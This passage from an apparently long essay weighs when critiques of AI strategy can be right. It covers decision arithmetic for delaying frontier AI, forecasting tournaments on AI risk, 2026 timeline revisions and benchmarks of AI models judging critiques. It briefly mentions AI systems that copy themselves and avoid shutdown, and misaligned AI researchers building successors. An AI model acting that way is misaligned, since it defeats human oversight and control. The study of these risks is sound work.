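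$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.34$$

If present methods were good enough to compel agreement on the question, centuries of disagreement would be very surprising, with a probability of perhaps 5%, compared with 90% if they were not. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the methods were good enough should therefore lower that to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but on any reasonable choice of them, lasting disagreement is weak evidence that a question has no answer and strong evidence that present methods do not compel agreement.

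Chalmers thinks that new methods, including formal, empirical, feminist and experimental philosophy, have all brought new insights but have not so far produced agreement on the big questions. It is less clear why, and distance from data does not seem to be a sufficient explanation, since many claims about the distant past or the very small are also far from any data. Nor does it seem sufficient that evolution did not equip people for philosophy, since it did not equip them for abstract mathematics either. Philosophers may gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, but Chalmers doubts that this could account for the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. He compares the situation to a key that does not fit a lock, and says that nobody yet has a good account of the key or the lock.

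Colin McGinn and van Inwagen suspect that humans are not clever enough to answer philosophical questions. Van Inwagen argues that humans are clearly not far above the level of intelligence that philosophy requires, and that being just barely at that level would be a coincidence, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be just barely at the level required for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the coincidence would not be unusual. He regards the matter as open.

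Lasting disagreement is stronger evidence that a question has no answer when the field's methods usually settle such questions. Mathematicians can usually settle a precise question by proof, yet they still disagree about the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove. Their disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of a question without an answer than disagreement about free will is.

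## What kind of answer a strategic question has

People who disagree about AI strategy have one advantage over philosophers who disagree about free will, because some of the things they argue about will either happen or not. But a strategic question usually involves more than a forecast. Two people may disagree about whether governments should delay the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) because they disagree about how likely such models are to cause a catastrophe, or about what would happen if governments did nothing. They may mean different things by "delay" or "catastrophe". They may also agree on all of that and still disagree about whether a safer future is worth postponing new medicines and losing income, and how much of each.

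### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, Berkeley professors of design and city planning, made the best-known argument that such questions have no true answers. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called the problems of social policy "wicked" and held that policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". They thought science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, which according to Wikipedia's *Wicked problem* include mathematics and chess. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Discussion questions on Webber & Rittel (Wicked Problems)* lists the supposed features of a wicked problem, including that it has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, that every attempt to solve it is one-shot, and that its solutions are good or bad, not true or false.

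Delaying AI fits this description well. One person sees the problem as an unsafe technology, another as a race between companies, and each formulation suggests a different remedy. There is no definite point at which a delay has lasted long enough. And nobody can delay AI for five years, then rerun those years without the delay to compare the results.

Critics of a policy can still be right about something, even if the policy itself is neither true nor false. A prescription is not true or false either, but a doctor who prescribes penicillin for a virus has made a mistake, because penicillin does not kill viruses. Likewise, "delay frontier AI for two years" is a proposal, but the claim that a two-year delay would halve the risk may be false. The list also includes the rule that planners have no right to be wrong, which makes sense only if they can be wrong about something, presumably the consequences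 of their actions.

Rittel and Webber have a better case about the proposal as a whole. They wrote that a society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity against which to measure a policy. A realist about values would deny this, but we can make considerable progress without settling that dispute if we separate the parts of the decision.

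### A worked decision

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody delays AI, and r the share of that risk that a delay would remove. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost of the delay, measured in the same units. If people should choose whatever has the best expected result, delay pays when

$$p \times r \times L > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{1}{p \times r}$$

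Suppose two people agree that p is 10% and r is 20%. Delay then lowers the risk by two percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if L is more than 50 times C. The first person puts L at 100 times C, perhaps because she counts all the future generations who would never be born. The second counts mainly people alive today and puts L at 30 times C. She favours delay and he opposes it only because their values differ.

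Now a critic persuades them both that the argument for p = 10% has a flaw and that 4% is a better estimate. The threshold rises to 125, and the first person changes her mind. The table shows this critique and others they might both accept.

| Critique | L/C must exceed | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Delay (L/C = 100) | No delay (L/C = 30) |
| Catastrophe is less likely (p = 4%) | 125 | No delay (100) | No delay (30) |
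| Catastrophe is more likely (p = 20%) | 25 | Delay (100) | Delay (30) |
| Delay removes less of the risk (r = 5%) | 200 | No delay (100) | No delay (30) |
| Delay costs half as much | 50 | Delay (200) | Delay (60) |

The critique that lowers p to 4% is equally right for both people, but it changes only her decision. A critique that lowered p to 6% would change neither person's decision, because the threshold would be about 83. So people's values affect whether an objection to the forecast matters to their decision, but not whether the objection is right. The table also shows that people who disagree on values can still agree about what to do. If p is 20%, both favour delay, and they have no practical reason to argue about future generations.

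A critique of p can be right about the future, or at least about what the present evidence implies about it, while a critique of r has to be right about a comparison between two futures, only one of which anyone will see. If companies in other countries would continue despite the delay, r may be close to zero. It may even be negative if the delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, and then no value of L makes delay worthwhile.

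Critiques of L and C can be about facts or values. How many patients would die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered is a factual question. How to weigh their deaths against a small chance of extinction is not obviously one, so a critic may have to appeal to something the other person already cares about. For instance, the critic could point out that the other person gives great weight to future generations when arguing about nuclear waste.

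Other objections don't dispute any of the four numbers. If one person uses "catastrophe" to mean extinction and another includes the death of half the population, their estimates of p don't conflict, and a critic who points this out is right about how they use the word. A critic may also reject the rule itself, arguing that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, however good the expected result. That objection is ethical, and it is as hard to settle as other objections in ethics.

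Large disagreements about p sometimes make no difference to the decision. With r still at 20%, anyone who puts L above 500 times C will favour delay whether p is 1% or 25%, and anyone who puts L below 20 times C will oppose it either way. One participant in a study of disagreement about AI risk made a similar point, saying that both figures were far too high and that the response should be the same for both.

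If L is large enough, this reasoning justifies almost any precaution against even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, a well-known difficulty that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big bang, low bar*, which compares AI to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* against its engineers' advice, accepts that the objection is reasonable in general. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

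It is also unclear whether anybody is entitled to a number for p. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, the Georgetown research centre CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and not from randomness. If a die has a star on the one side you can see, and may have stars on three sides you can't, you can be confident of a star only to the extent of 1/6, but a star is possible on 4/6 of the sides. A person who would only put p between 4% and 25% gets a threshold between 125 and 20. That leaves the first person in the example unsure what to do, while somebody who puts L at 10 times C can still oppose delay, because 10 is below every threshold in that range. *Big bang, low bar* responds that people have to use rough and contested probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. Both points seem right, because a range is more honest than a single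 figure, and a government that has only a range still has to decide.

### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

If disagreement about p came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, people should agree more after hearing them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice. In 2022 it recruited 169 specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events) for a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages over four months, and participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

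The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding could also be explained without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should make an alarming forecast for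 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024.

One complaint about the tournament was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other subjects to discuss. This applies less to FRI's second attempt, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

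At the start, the median forecast for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics. At the end, it was 20% and 0.12%. Argument didn't account for all of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

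Their explanation also shows why a forecast like this cannot simply be used as p in the formula. A person may think catastrophe is unlikely because she expects governments to act, perhaps by delaying AI. In that case, her low forecast is not an argument against delay. In the formula, p must be the chance of catastrophe if governments do not delay AI, which the participants' headline forecasts do not give.

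The disagreement is hard to explain by differences in what people meant. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or as a collapse to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly world output for at least a million years. Members of each group could also summarise the other side's arguments well. Differences in values should have mattered little, since the participants were predicting and not recommending, though what people want may still affect what they expect. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about a matter of fact, and the 22 participants could not resolve it by arguing.

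The two groups were closer on some other questions than on the headline figures. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

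Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. This makes the matter hard to settle by critique, because someone who already gives a long argument almost no weight will not become much more worried when a critic repairs one of its steps.

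### Looking for cruxes

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, most of them due to resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of what a fairly good crux looks like for a concerned person who starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. If it is, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it is no, she will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out at her present view:

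$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

At least half of each group found a question that was at least about 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while the concerned would be reassured if there were none, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet going by the participants' own figures, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

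Most cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. For both groups, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Some of this may be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

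The lack of movement is less unusual than it looks. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more refined. Those researchers could usually run a study together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100.

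### Forecasts that have come due

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
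| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results do not show that the experts were right about the danger. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. More importantly, people's accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. So a critic who told the superforecasters in 2022 that they were underestimating AI progress was right, but that alone did not make her right about extinction.

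More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Short-run results may be better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about whether it will be dangerous. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the scores are relevant to their disagreement with people who expect it later.

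Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI have moved, but it is not clear why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in one survey of AI researchers was 2061, and that by 2023 it had moved to 2047. The change could reflect learning, or the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. These explanations are hard to tell apart because different people answer each survey.

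The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an attempt to fix this by questioning the same people for three years. *Introducing LEAP* found that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale. Readers then correctly objected to how FRI had handled a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements, and FRI revised its report. The readers didn't need to know anything about 2040 to be right about this. The eighth round, which FRI describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025, so researchers can now begin to track how individuals change their minds.

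### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though its median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

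In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later they changed them drastically. METR, which had been given access to Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version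 of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

All of them now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that is so good at research that the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, previously gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

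Anyone who told the group in August that its model was too slow seems to have been right, and the group implicitly agreed by looking for the fault in the model. But outsiders cannot check the correction properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters also change direction quite often. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, almost everyone who changed their forecast in 2025 chose a later date, and everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

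The correction is also partial. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* still treats them as evidence that AI is automating AI research. Tadepalli objects to the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually dispute that step. They think the difficulty of collecting data in other fields will slow AI down, and METR did not study this.

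Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the METR report raises two people's probability of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 from 20% to 60%. The first thinks that if they arrive, there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of the year, so her overall probability of superintelligence by then rises from 10% to 30%. The second puts that chance at 5%, so his overall probability rises from 1% to 3%. Both have learned the same thing from the report, and both can be reasoning well. Tadepalli's objection would still be right if superintelligence did arrive in 2027, because it is about what METR's evidence supports.

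Lifland and colleagues also call for an urgent pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. The faster timetable supports this only when combined with other claims, such as that companies are not on track to align an AI researcher of this kind and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be disastrous. A critic could accept every date in the update and still reject one of these claims.

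### A rival outlook

On the same day, 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as a transformative technology. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. An AI might discover a drug in a week, but the clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reformed them.

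They also take the prospect of AI improving itself seriously, but doubt the usual evidence for it, which comes from tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November does not count against their view, because few results are easier to verify than a proof. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so we could learn within a year or two that they are wrong on this point.

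Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. They give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In terms of the formula, they are pointing to losses from delay that its supporters tend to leave out of C. They also want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

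That last point could change the decision without any argument about timelines. The first person thinks p is 10% and favours delay. If she became convinced that other defences would remove 60% of the risk whether or not anyone delayed AI, only a 4% risk would be left for a delay to reduce. The threshold would again be 125, and she would oppose delay. Someone who doubts that societies can build such defences in time would call the 60% wishful thinking, and that claim about institutions could itself be right or wrong.

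Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said it was hard to find a middle ground between their outlook and that of *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. FRI's participants understood the other worldview quite well, but their own views hardly changed. But the two groups who published on 10 November do not need a common worldview to disagree about whether AI agents can write an acceptable paper, or whether a hospital can shorten a trial.

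They may find the political parts harder. How much risk a delay removes depends on whether rival companies and governments would keep to it, and how well society can adapt depends on legislatures and professions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed an earlier essay by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that its technical predictions had mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. One essay is a small sample, but if the pattern is general, people are better at forecasting how fast AI will improve than whether a delay would work, and a decision about delay needs both forecasts.

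## How well AI models judge critiques

Judging a critique of an alignment plan is the kind of open-ended work on which Kapoor and colleagues think AI lags behind, because no proof checker can verify the judgement. Researchers can still compare a model's judgements with those of careful people, or plant a mistake in a text and see whether the model's review changes.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

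The broadest measurement so far is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues published on 12 August 2026. It combines three benchmarks into one score, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the highest possible result on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | How closely a model's ratings of critiques match those of human experts | 60% | About 85 |
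| ACCoRD | Whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Whether a model answers decision problems correctly | 20% | About 100 |

The weighted average of the three ceilings is 91. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

ACCoRD puts related questions to separate copies of the same model. For example, one copy might estimate the probability that fish are conscious, and another the probability that fish are conscious and it is wrong to eat them. If A is the first claim and B is the claim about eating fish, the answers should satisfy

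$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

because A is true whenever A and B are both true. A model that answers 40% and then 45% has made a mistake, whatever the truth about fish. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints for the dataset, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved themselves.

Consistency is a much weaker standard than accuracy. A model that answered 1% and 0.5% would satisfy the constraint but might still be badly wrong about fish. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) ran a separate set of consistency tests and found that models often failed them and that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones.

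DTBench covers situations in which someone can predict what an agent will do, or in which the agent deals with copies of itself. Philosophers disagree about the right choice in such cases, but many questions about them have definite answers. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the open box holds $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what one should expect on learning that one had made it:

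$$\begin{aligned}\text{closed box only: } & 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 \\ \text{both boxes: } & 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and even people who think the theory is false can agree that it does. According to Epoch AI, 407 of DTBench's questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box, and don't count towards the score. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, compared with 40% expected from random guessing, so DTBench is no longer useful for distinguishing between the best models.

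Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year after August 2026, and were very unsure about ACCoRD. Their published figures exclude models released after 10 August.

A model's general reputation is an imperfect guide to its score. Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 each led their company's models on many other benchmarks, but not on this index. Models with the same overall score can also differ on the index's component benchmarks. With 98 points on DTBench, a model would reach 73.6 overall by scoring 65 on LMCA and 75 on ACCoRD, or 72 on LMCA and 54 on ACCoRD. The LMCA score is the first one to check when choosing a model to judge critiques.

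### What a score of 85 would mean

A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge would not score 100, because experts sometimes misread a critique or hesitate between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that each human rating is the critique's true quality, Q, plus a random error, E, that has nothing to do with quality. The correlation between a perfect judge's ratings and the human ones is then

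$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}}$$

where Var measures how much something varies from one critique to the next. If r is 0.85, the fraction under the root is about 0.72, so 72% of the variation in human ratings comes from the quality of the critiques and 28% is noise.

On the same assumptions, the ratings of two equally good experts would correlate at only 0.72, because both sets are noisy. A model that judged as well as one of these experts would therefore score about 72, and one that judged far better than any of them would score about 85. A score well above 85 would be suspicious, because the model would have to be reproducing the experts' random errors, perhaps after seeing their ratings during training.

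The calculation assumes that experts make unrelated errors. If they make the same mistakes, a perfect judge will score lower. Suppose that quality accounts for 60% of the variation in the experts' ratings, shared mistakes for 12%, and individual noise for 28%. A perfect judge would score 77, since the square root of 0.60 is about 0.77, while a model that had also learned the shared mistakes would score 85. So when a strong model disagrees with the experts, its score doesn't show whether the model or the experts missed something.

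When a human rater and a model disagree about a critique, someone has to reread it to find out which of them misjudged it. In Cooper and colleagues' study, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques, went back over her biggest disagreements with the strongest models. This should have removed some human errors. But it may also have drawn her ratings towards the models', since no disagreement prompted her to reconsider critiques that she and the models had both misjudged.

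### Putting critiques in order

In 2025, only a few of the best models had a lower average squared error on the overall scores than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average score. This was partly because models use the scale differently from people. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured whether a model can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better.

If the model puts two critiques of a position in the wrong order, its error is the difference between their human scores. If it rates them equally, the error is half that difference, and if it orders them correctly, the error is zero. Reversing two critiques that the expert scored at 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing a pair at 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The ranking error is the average of these errors over the pairs for each position, and then over all positions.

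GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error in 2025, at 0.080. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and several small models did no better. On the 52 critiques that at least four people rated, the human raters' errors before discussion, measured against the group's final average, ranged from 0.007 to 0.024. GPT-5's error on the same critiques was 0.068. The figures for these 52 critiques are very rough, because GPT-5's margin of error was as large as its error.

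One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes was on the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. It gave an overall score of 0.9 to the critique of the first premise, which the human raters had scored at or near 0. The model wrote that the premise only describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what the belief is about, and called the critique devastating. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model examples of rated critiques beforehand led it to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

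### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a model's judgement by training it on the LMCA ratings. People usually get a rating from a model by having it write out its reasoning several times and averaging the ratings, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Training a model on written reasoning would also require examples of excellent reasoning, but the experts had mostly given only scores.

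The researchers instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to give a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each digit, d, and took the average:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \times P(d)$$

A model that puts 50% probability on 6 and 50% on 7 gives a rating of 6.5, and gives the same rating if asked again.

In a test before any training, Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8 both had higher ranking error when they skipped the reasoning. Qwen's error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it, almost a quarter lower.

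In 2025, by contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that extra "thinking", a longer stretch of reasoning before the answer, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. But the 2025 models wrote out an analysis before rating a critique even when their "thinking" was off, so that test compared more reasoning with less, whereas the newer one compared some reasoning with none. The newer test, which was small, suggests that a strong model judges critiques better if it reasons first, but it gives little evidence about whether a model that already reasons would gain from reasoning longer.

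The researchers trained Qwen by rewarding it for spreading its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating, which penalized small errors much less than large ones. If they had rewarded only a correct average, the model could have produced a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and went through each training set three times.

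The trained model had a lower ranking error than the original on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both those models reasoned before answering. On one of the five divisions, the researchers also trained a version for longer and translated the test critiques into Mandarin.

| Training | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
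|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes through 343 critiques | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes through 262 critiques | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Even with fewer critiques, longer training cut the error to slightly less than half its original level in English and slightly more than half in Mandarin. A few hundred ratings can hardly have taught the model philosophy, so the researchers conclude that it already had much of the ability but was not using it.

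The model may also have learned the preferences of Emery Cooper, the main rater. If it learned how much detail she thinks a critique needs, for example, it would do better on the test sets without judging critiques better in general. Testing the trained model on critiques that only other experts had rated could check for this.

### Fluent but weak critiques

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts thought nearly worthless. One test set contained 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The table shows how the model rated these critiques before training and how often it made the same large mistake after training.

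| Written by | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model's main fault was that it gave high scores to bad critiques of every kind. On average, it overrated human-written critiques by more than 0.5 and AI-written ones by a further 0.10. If it mistook the fluent, confident style of AI models for quality, that can account for only the further 0.10.

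The way Cooper and colleagues built the dataset may explain some of the remaining difference. They had models write many critiques and then selected some because AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the weak critiques in the dataset are more likely to be ones that mislead AI judges. The researchers who trained Qwen consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody selected the critiques to mislead Qwen in particular. The percentages are also based on only about 17 critiques by models and 4 by people.

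The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to find out whether it had only learned to recognise a style. It kept its advantage over the original model, and rewording hardly changed either model's ratings. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear, because after three passes the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. The single longer run suggests this was partly because training had stopped too early.

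So the exact wording of a critique explains neither the inflated ratings nor the improvement. But a paraphrase could preserve other superficial features, such as a critique's length, the order of its points or a habit of raising generic objections. A judge could exploit these in LMCA, because critiques by models tend to be weak, while long critiques by Cooper and her colleagues are almost always strong. A better test would have people and models each write up the same good and bad objections. If the trained model still rated the good objections higher, it could not be relying on who wrote them.

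### Flaws planted in research papers

A model that rates objections well may still fail to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI reviewers on this with 133 papers from leading AI conferences. They had a language model damage the logic of each paper in up to three ways:

- It overstated a finding. For example, a system that had beaten certain earlier models now "outperforms all existing models".
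- It added a result that no experiment supported, such as a gain of 7% in a paper that had measured only a gain of 5%.
- It weakened a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed.

This produced 391 flawed versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes to things like spelling or layout. If an AI reviewer notices the flaws, its reviews of the flawed versions should, on average, contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant difference on any of these measures for any reviewer they tested.

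To check that the method could detect a difference, the researchers created an artificial reviewer by taking ordinary AI reviews, adding a comment about the planted flaw and lowering the score. Its reviews of the flawed papers differed significantly on all three measures. The average difference was 1.7 times the normal variation between reviews of harmless versions, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer.

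The result is strong evidence about the reviewers in the study, but most of them ran on models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was a much worse judge of critiques than GPT-5, with a ranking error of 0.127. Some of the planted flaws may also not have been flaws. Human annotators thought about 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about which edits did.

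The AI reviews were also unstable. When Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of a paper and of a harmless variant, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. With so much random variation, a reviewer could catch an occasional flaw without producing a detectable average effect. For the same reason, a user who gets one review that doesn't mention a flaw has only weak evidence that the paper has none.

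Giving a general review is also harder than checking one step. Even when researchers told three models from 2026 to check Kocherlakota's proof, two missed the mistake at first, so newer models have not entirely overcome the problem.

### Writing objections and answering them

The index measures only how well models judge critiques, but Cooper and colleagues have a way to test how well models write them. One model writes a new critique of a position in LMCA, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and some expert-rated critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index. However, the second model might overrate weak critiques by other models, as Qwen did before training.

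*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tests the skill behind Gettier's objection. Models propose counterexamples to a definition, repair the definition and look for counterexamples to the new version. Repeating this process did not produce the improvement that philosophers have achieved over long periods. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody tested whether philosophers improve over a few quick rounds.

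*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models stand by their answers. A model first answers a question without any philosophical framing, then faces a philosophical challenge to its answer. In the longest version, which has four turns, it also receives a counter-argument from a rival philosophical authority and has to say whether it has changed its mind. The benchmark counts gradually abandoning the original answer over these turns as a failure. But a model that gives up a false belief because of a good argument has reasoned well, and one that never changes its answer may be ignoring the arguments. To distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, a test would need to include both sound and unsound objections and count how often the model yields to each.

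## What each view allows an AI critic to be trusted with

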